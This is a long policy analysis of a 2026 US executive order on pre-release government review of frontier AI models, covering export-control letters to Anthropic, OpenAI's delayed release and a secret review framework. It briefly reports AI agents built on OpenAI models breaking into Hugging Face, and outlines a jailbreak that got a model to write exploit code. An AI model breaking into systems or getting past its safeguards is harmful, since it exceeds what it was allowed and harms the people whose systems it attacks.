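Politico published the leaked draft, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced it in full. The draft is so close to the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that it is almost certainly genuine.

The signed order did cut the period of government access, as reported, from "up to 90 days" in the draft to "up to 30 days". The only other substantive change is whom officials are to consult at the Commerce Department. The draft named the director of NIST, while the signed order names the commerce secretary, acting through that director. The remaining differences are small changes of wording, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

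Several reports overstated the change between the draft and the signed order. The Next Web described the draft's 90-day review as mandatory and the signed version as voluntary, but both texts describe the framework as voluntary and contain the same ban on compulsory licensing. SiliconANGLE wrote that developers would have had to submit models "at least" 90 days ahead, but the draft set 90 days as the maximum. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) correctly calls the two versions nearly identical.

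The comparison also suggests that absent chief executives were not the only reason for the delay. If they had been, officials could have signed the same text on another day. Instead, officials changed the length of the review, which companies had reportedly complained about, and kept the Treasury's role and the classified test. This fits the view that industry pressure shaped the order, but it can't show whose objection counted, or whether the companies at the briefing had more influence than people who telephoned the president.

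### What the signed order requires

Trump signed the order on 2 June and the Federal Register published it on 5 June. Most of it concerns the government's own defences. The Defense Department and the committee that oversees the most sensitive government networks had 30 days, until 2 July, to give priority to protecting their systems. CISA had to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies by the same date. It also had to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The White House budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cyber-security specialists.

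Section 3 of the order covers the review of AI models and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the lead and had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI, which had announced its new testing agreements only four weeks earlier. Companies that had signed those agreements could not tell from the order whether the new review would replace CAISI's tests or add to them.

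Officials had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at hacking, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. In each case, the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, and the order does not provide for an appeal.

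The order also required officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but left officials to decide which developers to consult and whether to consult anyone else. The framework must allow a developer to ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cyber-security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access, such as a government tester, will steal or leak the model. These terms matter because an unreleased model is one of a company's most valuable secrets, and possibly a dangerous one. But the order doesn't specify the protections or whether nondisclosure binds the officials, the company or both. The law firm Steptoe noted that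 the order also leaves "trusted partners" undefined, so it was unclear how a developer's intellectual property would be protected once those partners had the model.

Under the order, section 3 does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the section can't be used to make a developer wait for permission. Officials keep their powers under other laws, and later in June the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Still, the White House played down its role, denying in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, as *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports.

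Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Section 5 contains the standard clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If officials mishandled a developer's model, the developer would have to sue under another law or a contract.

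### When the 30 days begin

The order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes this timing correctly, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release".

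The difference can amount to months. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, government access could start on 1 September, three months before the public release. On Fortune's reading, it would start on 1 November, a month after the partners received the model.

Mythos shows why the drafters might have wanted the earlier date. Anthropic gave the model to its partners and had no plans for a general release, so a period counted back from public release would never have begun. The wording may also explain the worry about allied countries. If a foreign testing body counted as a trusted partner, it would have to wait until the American government's period was over.

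The leaked draft used the same phrase with 90 days, so the confusion did not come from a late change. It may have started with the 19 May briefing, since The Information's sources also spoke of public release. The sources may have simplified what they heard, or officials may have described the plan loosely. Companies that received the draft could check the wording, unlike readers of the news.

### What the order makes secret

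Of the four parts of a review, Trump ordered officials to classify only one, the test.

| Part of the review | What the order provides | Secrecy in the order |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Officials design a framework with developers and set a threshold | No instruction to publish or withhold the framework; the threshold's status is unclear |
| The test | A benchmarking process for hacking ability | Classified |
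| The company's data and results | Access under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms; officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Confidential, on terms left to officials |
| The participants | Developers and officials choose trusted partners together | No instruction to publish or withhold names |

The nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access to a company's model, so they are a poor basis for keeping the framework itself secret. Officials who wanted to withhold it would need other reasons.

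The order does give researchers one possible way to see officials' assessments, because it tells officials to share them with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". But the phrase sets no deadline and no test for what is appropriate, so a university laboratory that had received nothing by August could not show that anyone had broken the order.

Participants were just as hard to identify. In mid-July American Banker noted that the government had not named the covered frontier models. Without those names, the small banks and hospitals that the order was meant to help could not plan to use a covered model. Meanwhile Anthropic was already running a private version of the trusted-partner scheme. On the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that it would extend access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the US government and others.

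### GOLD EAGLE

The order also required the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, which does not appear in the order. The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, but officials said the clearinghouse was already operating, so the Treasury may have set it up on time.

The clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, is meant to stop defenders from wasting effort. When many organisations scan the same software with AI, they find the same flaws and send duplicate reports to its overworked maintainers. GOLD EAGLE collects these reports through a platform built by the government and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its staff check that each flaw is real, and engineers from government and industry then decide which to repair first. An anonymous senior White House official said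 in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that the work would also use closed models such as Mythos to find flaws.

Officials have good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, as they had with the firmware weakness in 2010. The senior official said the administrators were still working out how to pass on the information without leaks.

That does not justify withholding the names of participating companies, but the White House named none in its launch statement. At the end of July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed important open questions for businesses. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, but it does not say whether the agency may use the flaws reported there for its own hacking before someone repairs them. Adamski's remark had pointed to this gap, and companies would want to know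 the answer before deciding whether to report flaws in their own software.

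## June and July 2026: private instructions on particular models

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the framework, but developers kept releasing models. Officials dealt with these models one at a time, through letters, phone calls and private requests. Within four weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

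### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch. The Information reported that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

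Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

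Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a similar account that an unnamed official gave Axios. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request. It describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well refuse a request it thought was based on a mistake.

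At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

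Anthropic told the public about the ban that evening. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so reporters had to get copies of the letter themselves. On Monday 15 June, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might use the models. Bloomberg published the letter's text the next day. Customers knew within hours that they had lost a service, but they didn't learn which law the government had used until the letter leaked.

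Members of Congress also lacked information. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models could do the same things, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction removed.

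### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick eased the ban in a second letter on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations to use it. Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

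By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to share its reports on misuse before publishing them and to take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that became GOLD EAGLE.

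Lutnick's final letter listed three broader commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. If Anthropic broke them, Commerce could reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms remained undisclosed and that the letter set no criteria for a new ban and provided no hearing or appeal. Other developers could learn from Anthropic's account roughly what had satisfied officials, but not how much of it officials would demand next time.

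It is still unclear whether the jailbreak justified the shutdown. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cyber-security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but Sacks said that the jailbreak made Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon.

The government said it had made its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, including those Commerce had found inadequate, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

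That doesn't settle the matter, because a strong set of safeguards can still have one serious weakness. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not unusually dangerous, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders would need Amazon's report and the government's assessment to judge what else the technique could have unlocked.

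### Export controls by private letter

Most export controls are public. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publishes lists of the goods, software and technical information that companies need a licence to send abroad. The rules also let BIS send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule usually requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chip-making equipment from particular Chinese buyers, and they often come before a public rule.

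Commerce used an "is informed" letter against Anthropic. Two news agencies saw the letter, and Kessler defended it before Congress. He said it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Sending a private letter was therefore normal, but applying one to an AI model was new. Lutnick cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But his ban covered every foreigner, so even a Canadian lawyer in Toronto lost access. He also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*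 (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

A more basic problem is that using a model may not involve an export. When the lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the computer running the model sends her an answer, but she never receives the weights. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

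Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a precedent against this argument. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in America the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes use it to work out the source code that people wrote. If the possibility of such difficult copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a conversation with a chatbot one.

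Alan Rozenshtein, the legal scholar who had supported the milder draft of the order, suggested another argument. A model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. He called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter. The argument is harder to use because Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole rather than any dangerous answers.

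Commerce lifted the controls before any court had ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls left no ban for a judge to stop. A private letter that officials withdraw after 18 days is difficult to test in court, and they can send another on the same uncertain legal basis.

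Commerce also had a more open way to act. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could define the capabilities that worried the government in technical terms and publish a control in a temporary category of its export list. All developers would then know what those capabilities were. At the House hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through letters to individual companies. When Keith Self, a Republican, asked about the bureau's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

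### GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber

OpenAI avoided a ban by agreeing to a delay. On Wednesday 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) relays an Axios report that the request came from ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Decoder, citing The Information, wrote that Lutnick also phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. OpenAI had already told senior officials about the limited release.

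The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part, which could mean only that it sent them a list. Altman described far more government control in the internal memo, writing that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". His public comments were closer to the memo. He supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

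The public therefore learned about the restriction as it began, whereas Anthropic's customers learned about theirs when the service stopped. But OpenAI did not name the partners, so other companies could not tell whether their competitors were using the model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. Altman had told staff to hope for a wait of a couple of weeks.

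During the preview, the government was also discussing broader standards with the industry. Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the talks covered benchmarks, release timelines, and who could use new models in America and abroad, and that an announcement could come within a week. The framework took until the end of July, and the companies went on making their own arrangements.

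Google's early sharing of 3.5 Flash Cyber, which the company disclosed on 21 July, is the least contentious of the three cases. Google DeepMind's May agreement with CAISI already provided for testing before release, so Google may simply have been following it. Outsiders can't tell from early access alone what the testers found or whether officials asked for changes.

### When a request becomes a threat

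A company that gives in to government pressure over the phone usually has no formal order to challenge. But the Constitution limits informal pressure too, and the Supreme Court explained how in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easier on breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that the allegations, if true, showed a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

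Under *Vullo*, an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not do something that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider her tone and choice of words, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

The *Vullo* test is a poor fit for the GPT-5.6 request. Lutnick's reported call meets part of it. He headed the department that had just taken a competitor's models offline, so Altman had good reason to take a warning seriously even if Lutnick named no penalty. But the test also requires a threat to be aimed at speech, and the officials' apparent aim was to stop people from using GPT-5.6 for hacking. OpenAI could argue that a model's answers are protected speech. Even if a court agreed, the company would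 have to show that officials wanted to suppress that speech, rather than delay a product they thought dangerous.

A better argument for Anthropic might be that officials were punishing it for its views. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. When Commerce imposed the export controls, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

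This makes retaliation a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence is mixed. Hegseth did not write the letter. Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act, and a government that wanted to punish the company would have had little reason to lift the controls after 18 days. To rely on *Vullo*, Anthropic would need evidence of what Lutnick and his advisers were trying to do, and such evidence is hard to find when the communications were private letters and phone calls.

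### Whether the review is voluntary

The review is formally voluntary, since the order rules out using it to impose licensing. The companies' statements partly support this. OpenAI presented the limited preview as a short-term step, and Anthropic offered to help develop a "shared, voluntary" standard for the industry. But both companies had reasons to sound co-operative, because they had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and investors would not welcome another sudden ban. Anthropic also made its offer on the day Commerce gave it back its models. In the same post it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, which suggests it was not satisfied with the existing arrangement.

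Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that refusing could hurt a developer, because in it a named official linked the voluntary review to export controls before Congress. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global understood him to mean companies that did not follow the route set out in the June order. The link was more direct for Anthropic, because Lutnick had made its co-operation on future releases a condition of keeping the controls off.

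The government can also pressure developers as a customer. It told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the dispute with the Pentagon, and the supply-chain label could discourage military contractors from using them too. Rozenshtein called the label legally dubious, and in mid-June Anthropic was still fighting it in court. The dispute was about how the military could use the company's models, so it does not prove that a developer would lose contracts for skipping a pre-release review. But it showed other developers that the administration was willing to use its buying power against a company that refused its terms.

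Developers still had some freedom. Altman complained publicly about the government's role, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later. A developer with enough money and patience might have won a court challenge to the export controls. But a lawsuit can take months, and Anthropic lost two products in an evening. Any large developer that runs its models as an online service would have had to consider that risk before refusing a request.

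Asked on 2 September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked," and said that the company was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). That doesn't sound very voluntary, though he may have been thinking of the Fable 5 repairs rather than the review. Even so, developers had good reason to think the government expected them to participate, although the order gave it no power to require this.

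## August 2026: the finished framework is shown to invited companies only

By late July officials had held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies were complaining that the government's reviews were inconsistent. They hoped the framework would settle the procedure, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to go further and create an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. It was unclear whether he meant this as part of the order or as a separate scheme. On 29 July *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a nearly finished framework, but outsiders still didn't know how the review would work, which models it would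 cover or whether it was really voluntary.

### The draft in late July

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have had a say in the wording. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) relays a Politico report that the three companies reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that ONCD circulated the draft and that the companies submitted their edits jointly. The blog also relied on others' reporting, so the joint submission is less certain than the review. If the edits were joint, officials received one agreed position from three competitors and may not have heard where the companies differed.

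When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it was working with the administration to develop the framework and a "repeatable process" for later models, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A White House official told Axios in August that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than the three, but did not say whether any of the others had seen a draft.

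This is harder to reconcile with Semafor's sources, who said on the morning of 4 August that the three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Later reporting makes it more likely that the three had read something substantial. On 9 September Mitchell reported that companies had sent back "red lines" (changes marked on the text), which they could hardly have done without seeing the wording. Semafor's sources may have meant the finished version, dated 31 July. No account lists Meta among the companies that read the draft.

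Outsiders don't know which edits officials accepted, because nobody has published either version of the framework.

### The briefing of 4 August

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, the previous Saturday. The White House would not tell Axios what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On the day of the briefing Forlini called the text a "current draft" and was unsure whether officials had finished it. Later evidence favours the official's account. Mitchell's sources referred in September to a "final copy", and Bot Mutiny says the date of 31 July comes from the government's court index.

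Five people told The Information that the White House had invited staff from major technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) described the expected guests as "senior representatives", while Axios called the briefing "staff-level". Both descriptions can be right, because officials in Washington call a meeting "staff-level" when no chief executives or cabinet secretaries attend, and a company's head of policy could attend such a meeting.

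The lists of companies also differ. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published one of the fuller lists but did not say where its information came from.

| Account | Companies named | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Unnamed people, before the meeting, on who planned to attend |
| SiliconANGLE | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Press account from the day before, on who was expected |
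| Forlini | Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" | Unnamed sources, on the day |
| Axios | Nvidia | Unnamed sources, on the day |
| Nolan | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Reported two days later; one unnamed source said only a handful of companies were in the room |
| AI Now Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Nvidia | No source given for the list |

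OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly attended, and Google, Meta and Nvidia probably did too. The evidence that Microsoft attended comes mainly from Forlini, who was the first to report it. The accounts disagree more about smaller companies, because Nolan's source and Semafor both spoke of a handful of firms. Axios wrote of "meetings" in the plural, so officials may have briefed several groups separately, and someone at one meeting might not have known about the others. But no account names a smaller company, so the claim that anyone outside the largest firms saw the text depends on one phrase from unnamed sources.

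Mitchell reported that officials did not let the guests scan or photograph the document, so in September the companies were still relying largely on memory. That is awkward for a procedure, because a company lawyer needs the exact wording to know whether a developer "must" or "should" do something. The restriction also makes the press accounts less reliable, because the sources were presumably recalling a text they had read once or repeating what a colleague remembered.

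At the same briefing, officials told the companies that the text would stay private. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. An official came closest to explaining the decision the day before, saying that unclassified documents need not go to everyone.

Accounts also differ on who proposed a public event. Semafor's sources said officials had told the companies of plans to hold one later in August to promote the framework, whereas Forlini wrote that attendees had suggested it. The Information reported that the invitation had already mentioned an unspecified "related event", which suggests that the plan came from the White House. There is no clear evidence that the event took place.

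### First reactions

People who agree on little else about AI criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman co-sponsoring a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, said such decisions belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable rules, argued in a post quoted by Nolan that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

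Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats had written to the administration before the meeting. They asked what standard officials used to judge whether a model was a national-security risk, which agencies decided, what legal authority the administration had for the June export controls and what a company could do if it disagreed. They also argued that unpredictable American policy would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that the unpredictability did some harm but that Chinese models appealed to customers mainly because of their price.

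The senators' questions would have been reasonable even if officials had published the framework, since several concerned the earlier action against Anthropic. But a published version might have answered the questions about standards and agencies. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

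### The reported contents

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from two articles published within two days of the briefing, Mitchell's for Axios and Nolan's for Fortune. Mitchell spoke to several people briefed on the meetings. Nolan had at least one source of her own, though that person may also have spoken to Axios, and she took some details from published reports. Every entry in the table below relies on unnamed sources, except the 30 days, which the order sets out.

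| Reported term | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Covers closed models only | Mitchell, from several people; Nolan, from people familiar with the process | Fairly strong: two reporters agree |
| Does not restrict open models once released | Mitchell | Moderate: a specific clause, but one outlet |
| Leaves "state of the art" and "national security risk" undefined | Mitchell; a source of Nolan's; a further complaint in Mitchell's September report | Fairly strong: the accounts agree over five weeks |
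| Up to 30 days of government access | The published order | Strong |
| Secure storage of the model | Mitchell | Moderate: one outlet, with no detail on who stores it |
| Detailed logs of access | Mitchell | Moderate: one outlet |
| Limits on employees' access | Mitchell; Nolan quotes the same words | Weak: in effect one account, and unclear about whose employees |
| Review by officials from several offices | Mitchell; Nolan | Moderate: consistent with the order, but no offices named |
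| Submission close to public release | Mitchell, from people familiar with the discussions; Nolan, citing reports | Moderate as an account of what officials said; it may not be in the text |
| No process for companies to report incidents publicly | Mitchell, in September | Moderate: several sources, one outlet |

### What the terms would require of a developer

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models this way. Most developers know whether they intend to publish the weights, so this part of the definition is fairly easy to apply. It is less clear how to classify a model if a company sells access to it for six months and then publishes the weights. Nolan found that even companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one for review.

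The rest of the definition is much harder to use. "State of the art" could mean better than every rival at hacking, the June order's concern, or better at something else, such as biology. A developer would also need to know when to make the comparison, because a model that leads the field when training ends may no longer lead when it goes on sale. One of Mitchell's sources complained in September that officials were in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

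The order told officials to build a classified benchmark, so the vagueness may mean only that they put the exact threshold in a separate document that most of the staff at the briefing were not cleared to see. A developer could then ask officials whether its model was covered, as the order allows, but it would have to tell the government about an unannounced product to get an answer. In September, Mitchell's sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government.

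The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so a developer must have its model ready for officials up to a month before its first outside users get it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the test more realistic, since a model's abilities and safeguards can change a lot late in development. It may also suit the companies, because they keep an unfinished product to themselves for longer. But if testers find a serious problem on the 25th day, the developer has to postpone the launch or release the model with a known weakness. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs.

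Late submission has another drawback, because developers use new models themselves before selling them. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nolan noted that an unreleased model had played a part. A review in the last month before launch would probably come too late to prevent such an accident. According to Mitchell, the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. A developer could follow the framework without disclosing a break-in, unless another law required it to. Asked about this gap, a White House official said only that work with industry on implementing the framework was continuing.

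The storage requirement could mean two things, because the order refers only to "access". If the model must be stored in a government facility, the developer has to hand over a copy of its weights and trust officials to protect them from theft. The government would also need enough specialised chips to run the model. If the developer can keep the model in a sealed-off part of its own data centre, it has to set aside computers and let government testers in, but the weights never leave its control.

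Access logs, a more routine measure, would record who used the model, when and perhaps for what, so that investigators could trace a leak. A large developer probably keeps such logs already. It would gain more from seeing the logs of government testers, who might otherwise learn a good deal about its product without leaving a record it could check.

The limit on employees' access would be the most burdensome term if it applied to the developer. Mitchell wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan took this to mean the company's own staff. On that reading, engineers might have to stop using their newest model for everyday work in the month before launch, and they could have trouble fixing a weakness that the testers found. However, the order calls for protections against insider risk in connection with the government's access, so the limit may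 apply to government employees, or to both groups. The published reports don't make clear which employees it covers.

Review by several offices would bring in more kinds of expertise, such as the NSA's knowledge of hacking and the Treasury's of banks. It would also give more people access to the model and could leave the company with several sets of questions. In June OpenAI reportedly learned late in the process that more agencies needed to approve GPT-5.6. A single office with the power to give a final answer would have been an obvious remedy, but nobody has reported that the framework creates one.

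### OpenAI submits Astra

OpenAI is the first company known to have acknowledged using the review. Shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had examined the model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying that the process was not mandatory, "But we of course did it." He called the process productive. Astra was an obvious candidate for review because it was the first model to reach the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber-security risk.

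Altman's statement is good evidence that a review took place, because he was speaking on the record about his own company, but it is much weaker evidence that the review was thorough. In the remarks NDTV Profit reported, he did not say how long officials had the model, which offices tested it, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. NDTV Profit's account does not include the administration's side.

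OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September, 30 days after the White House briefing, which suggests that the government's review either started quickly or was short. Officials could have had the full review period under the finished framework only if they got access to Astra on about the day they presented the framework. They may have started reviewing Astra earlier under OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI, in which case it was a less complete trial of the new procedure than it seemed.

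Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, also mentioned the US review when the company launched Astra. She notes that the review is voluntary and is not preclearance. The government has not said publicly what would count as passing, though a customer who hears that it has reviewed a model might assume the model passed.

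OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public safety report on the model, has sections on outside testing by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a private group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The tests examined the model's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it. OpenAI chose how to present them, but readers at least know who ran them and broadly what they covered.

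CAISI, another possible source of information about American tests, had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November "superintelligence" had replaced "AI" in the centre's name, and a White House office had asked its staff to report to it informally, according to two unnamed former officials in an Associated Press story, carried in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. It had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, would have made it hard to test many models thoroughly.

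It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google or any other developer has since submitted a model under the framework. Companies have no known duty to announce a submission, and the government has not published a list of submissions.

### Still no text in December

In mid-September, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shared 132 pages that the White House science office had released under FOIA. The title was partly a joke, because officials had blacked out almost everything and the pages revealed little beyond the names of two people involved in the discussions. At the end of October, the government was still withholding the framework in full.

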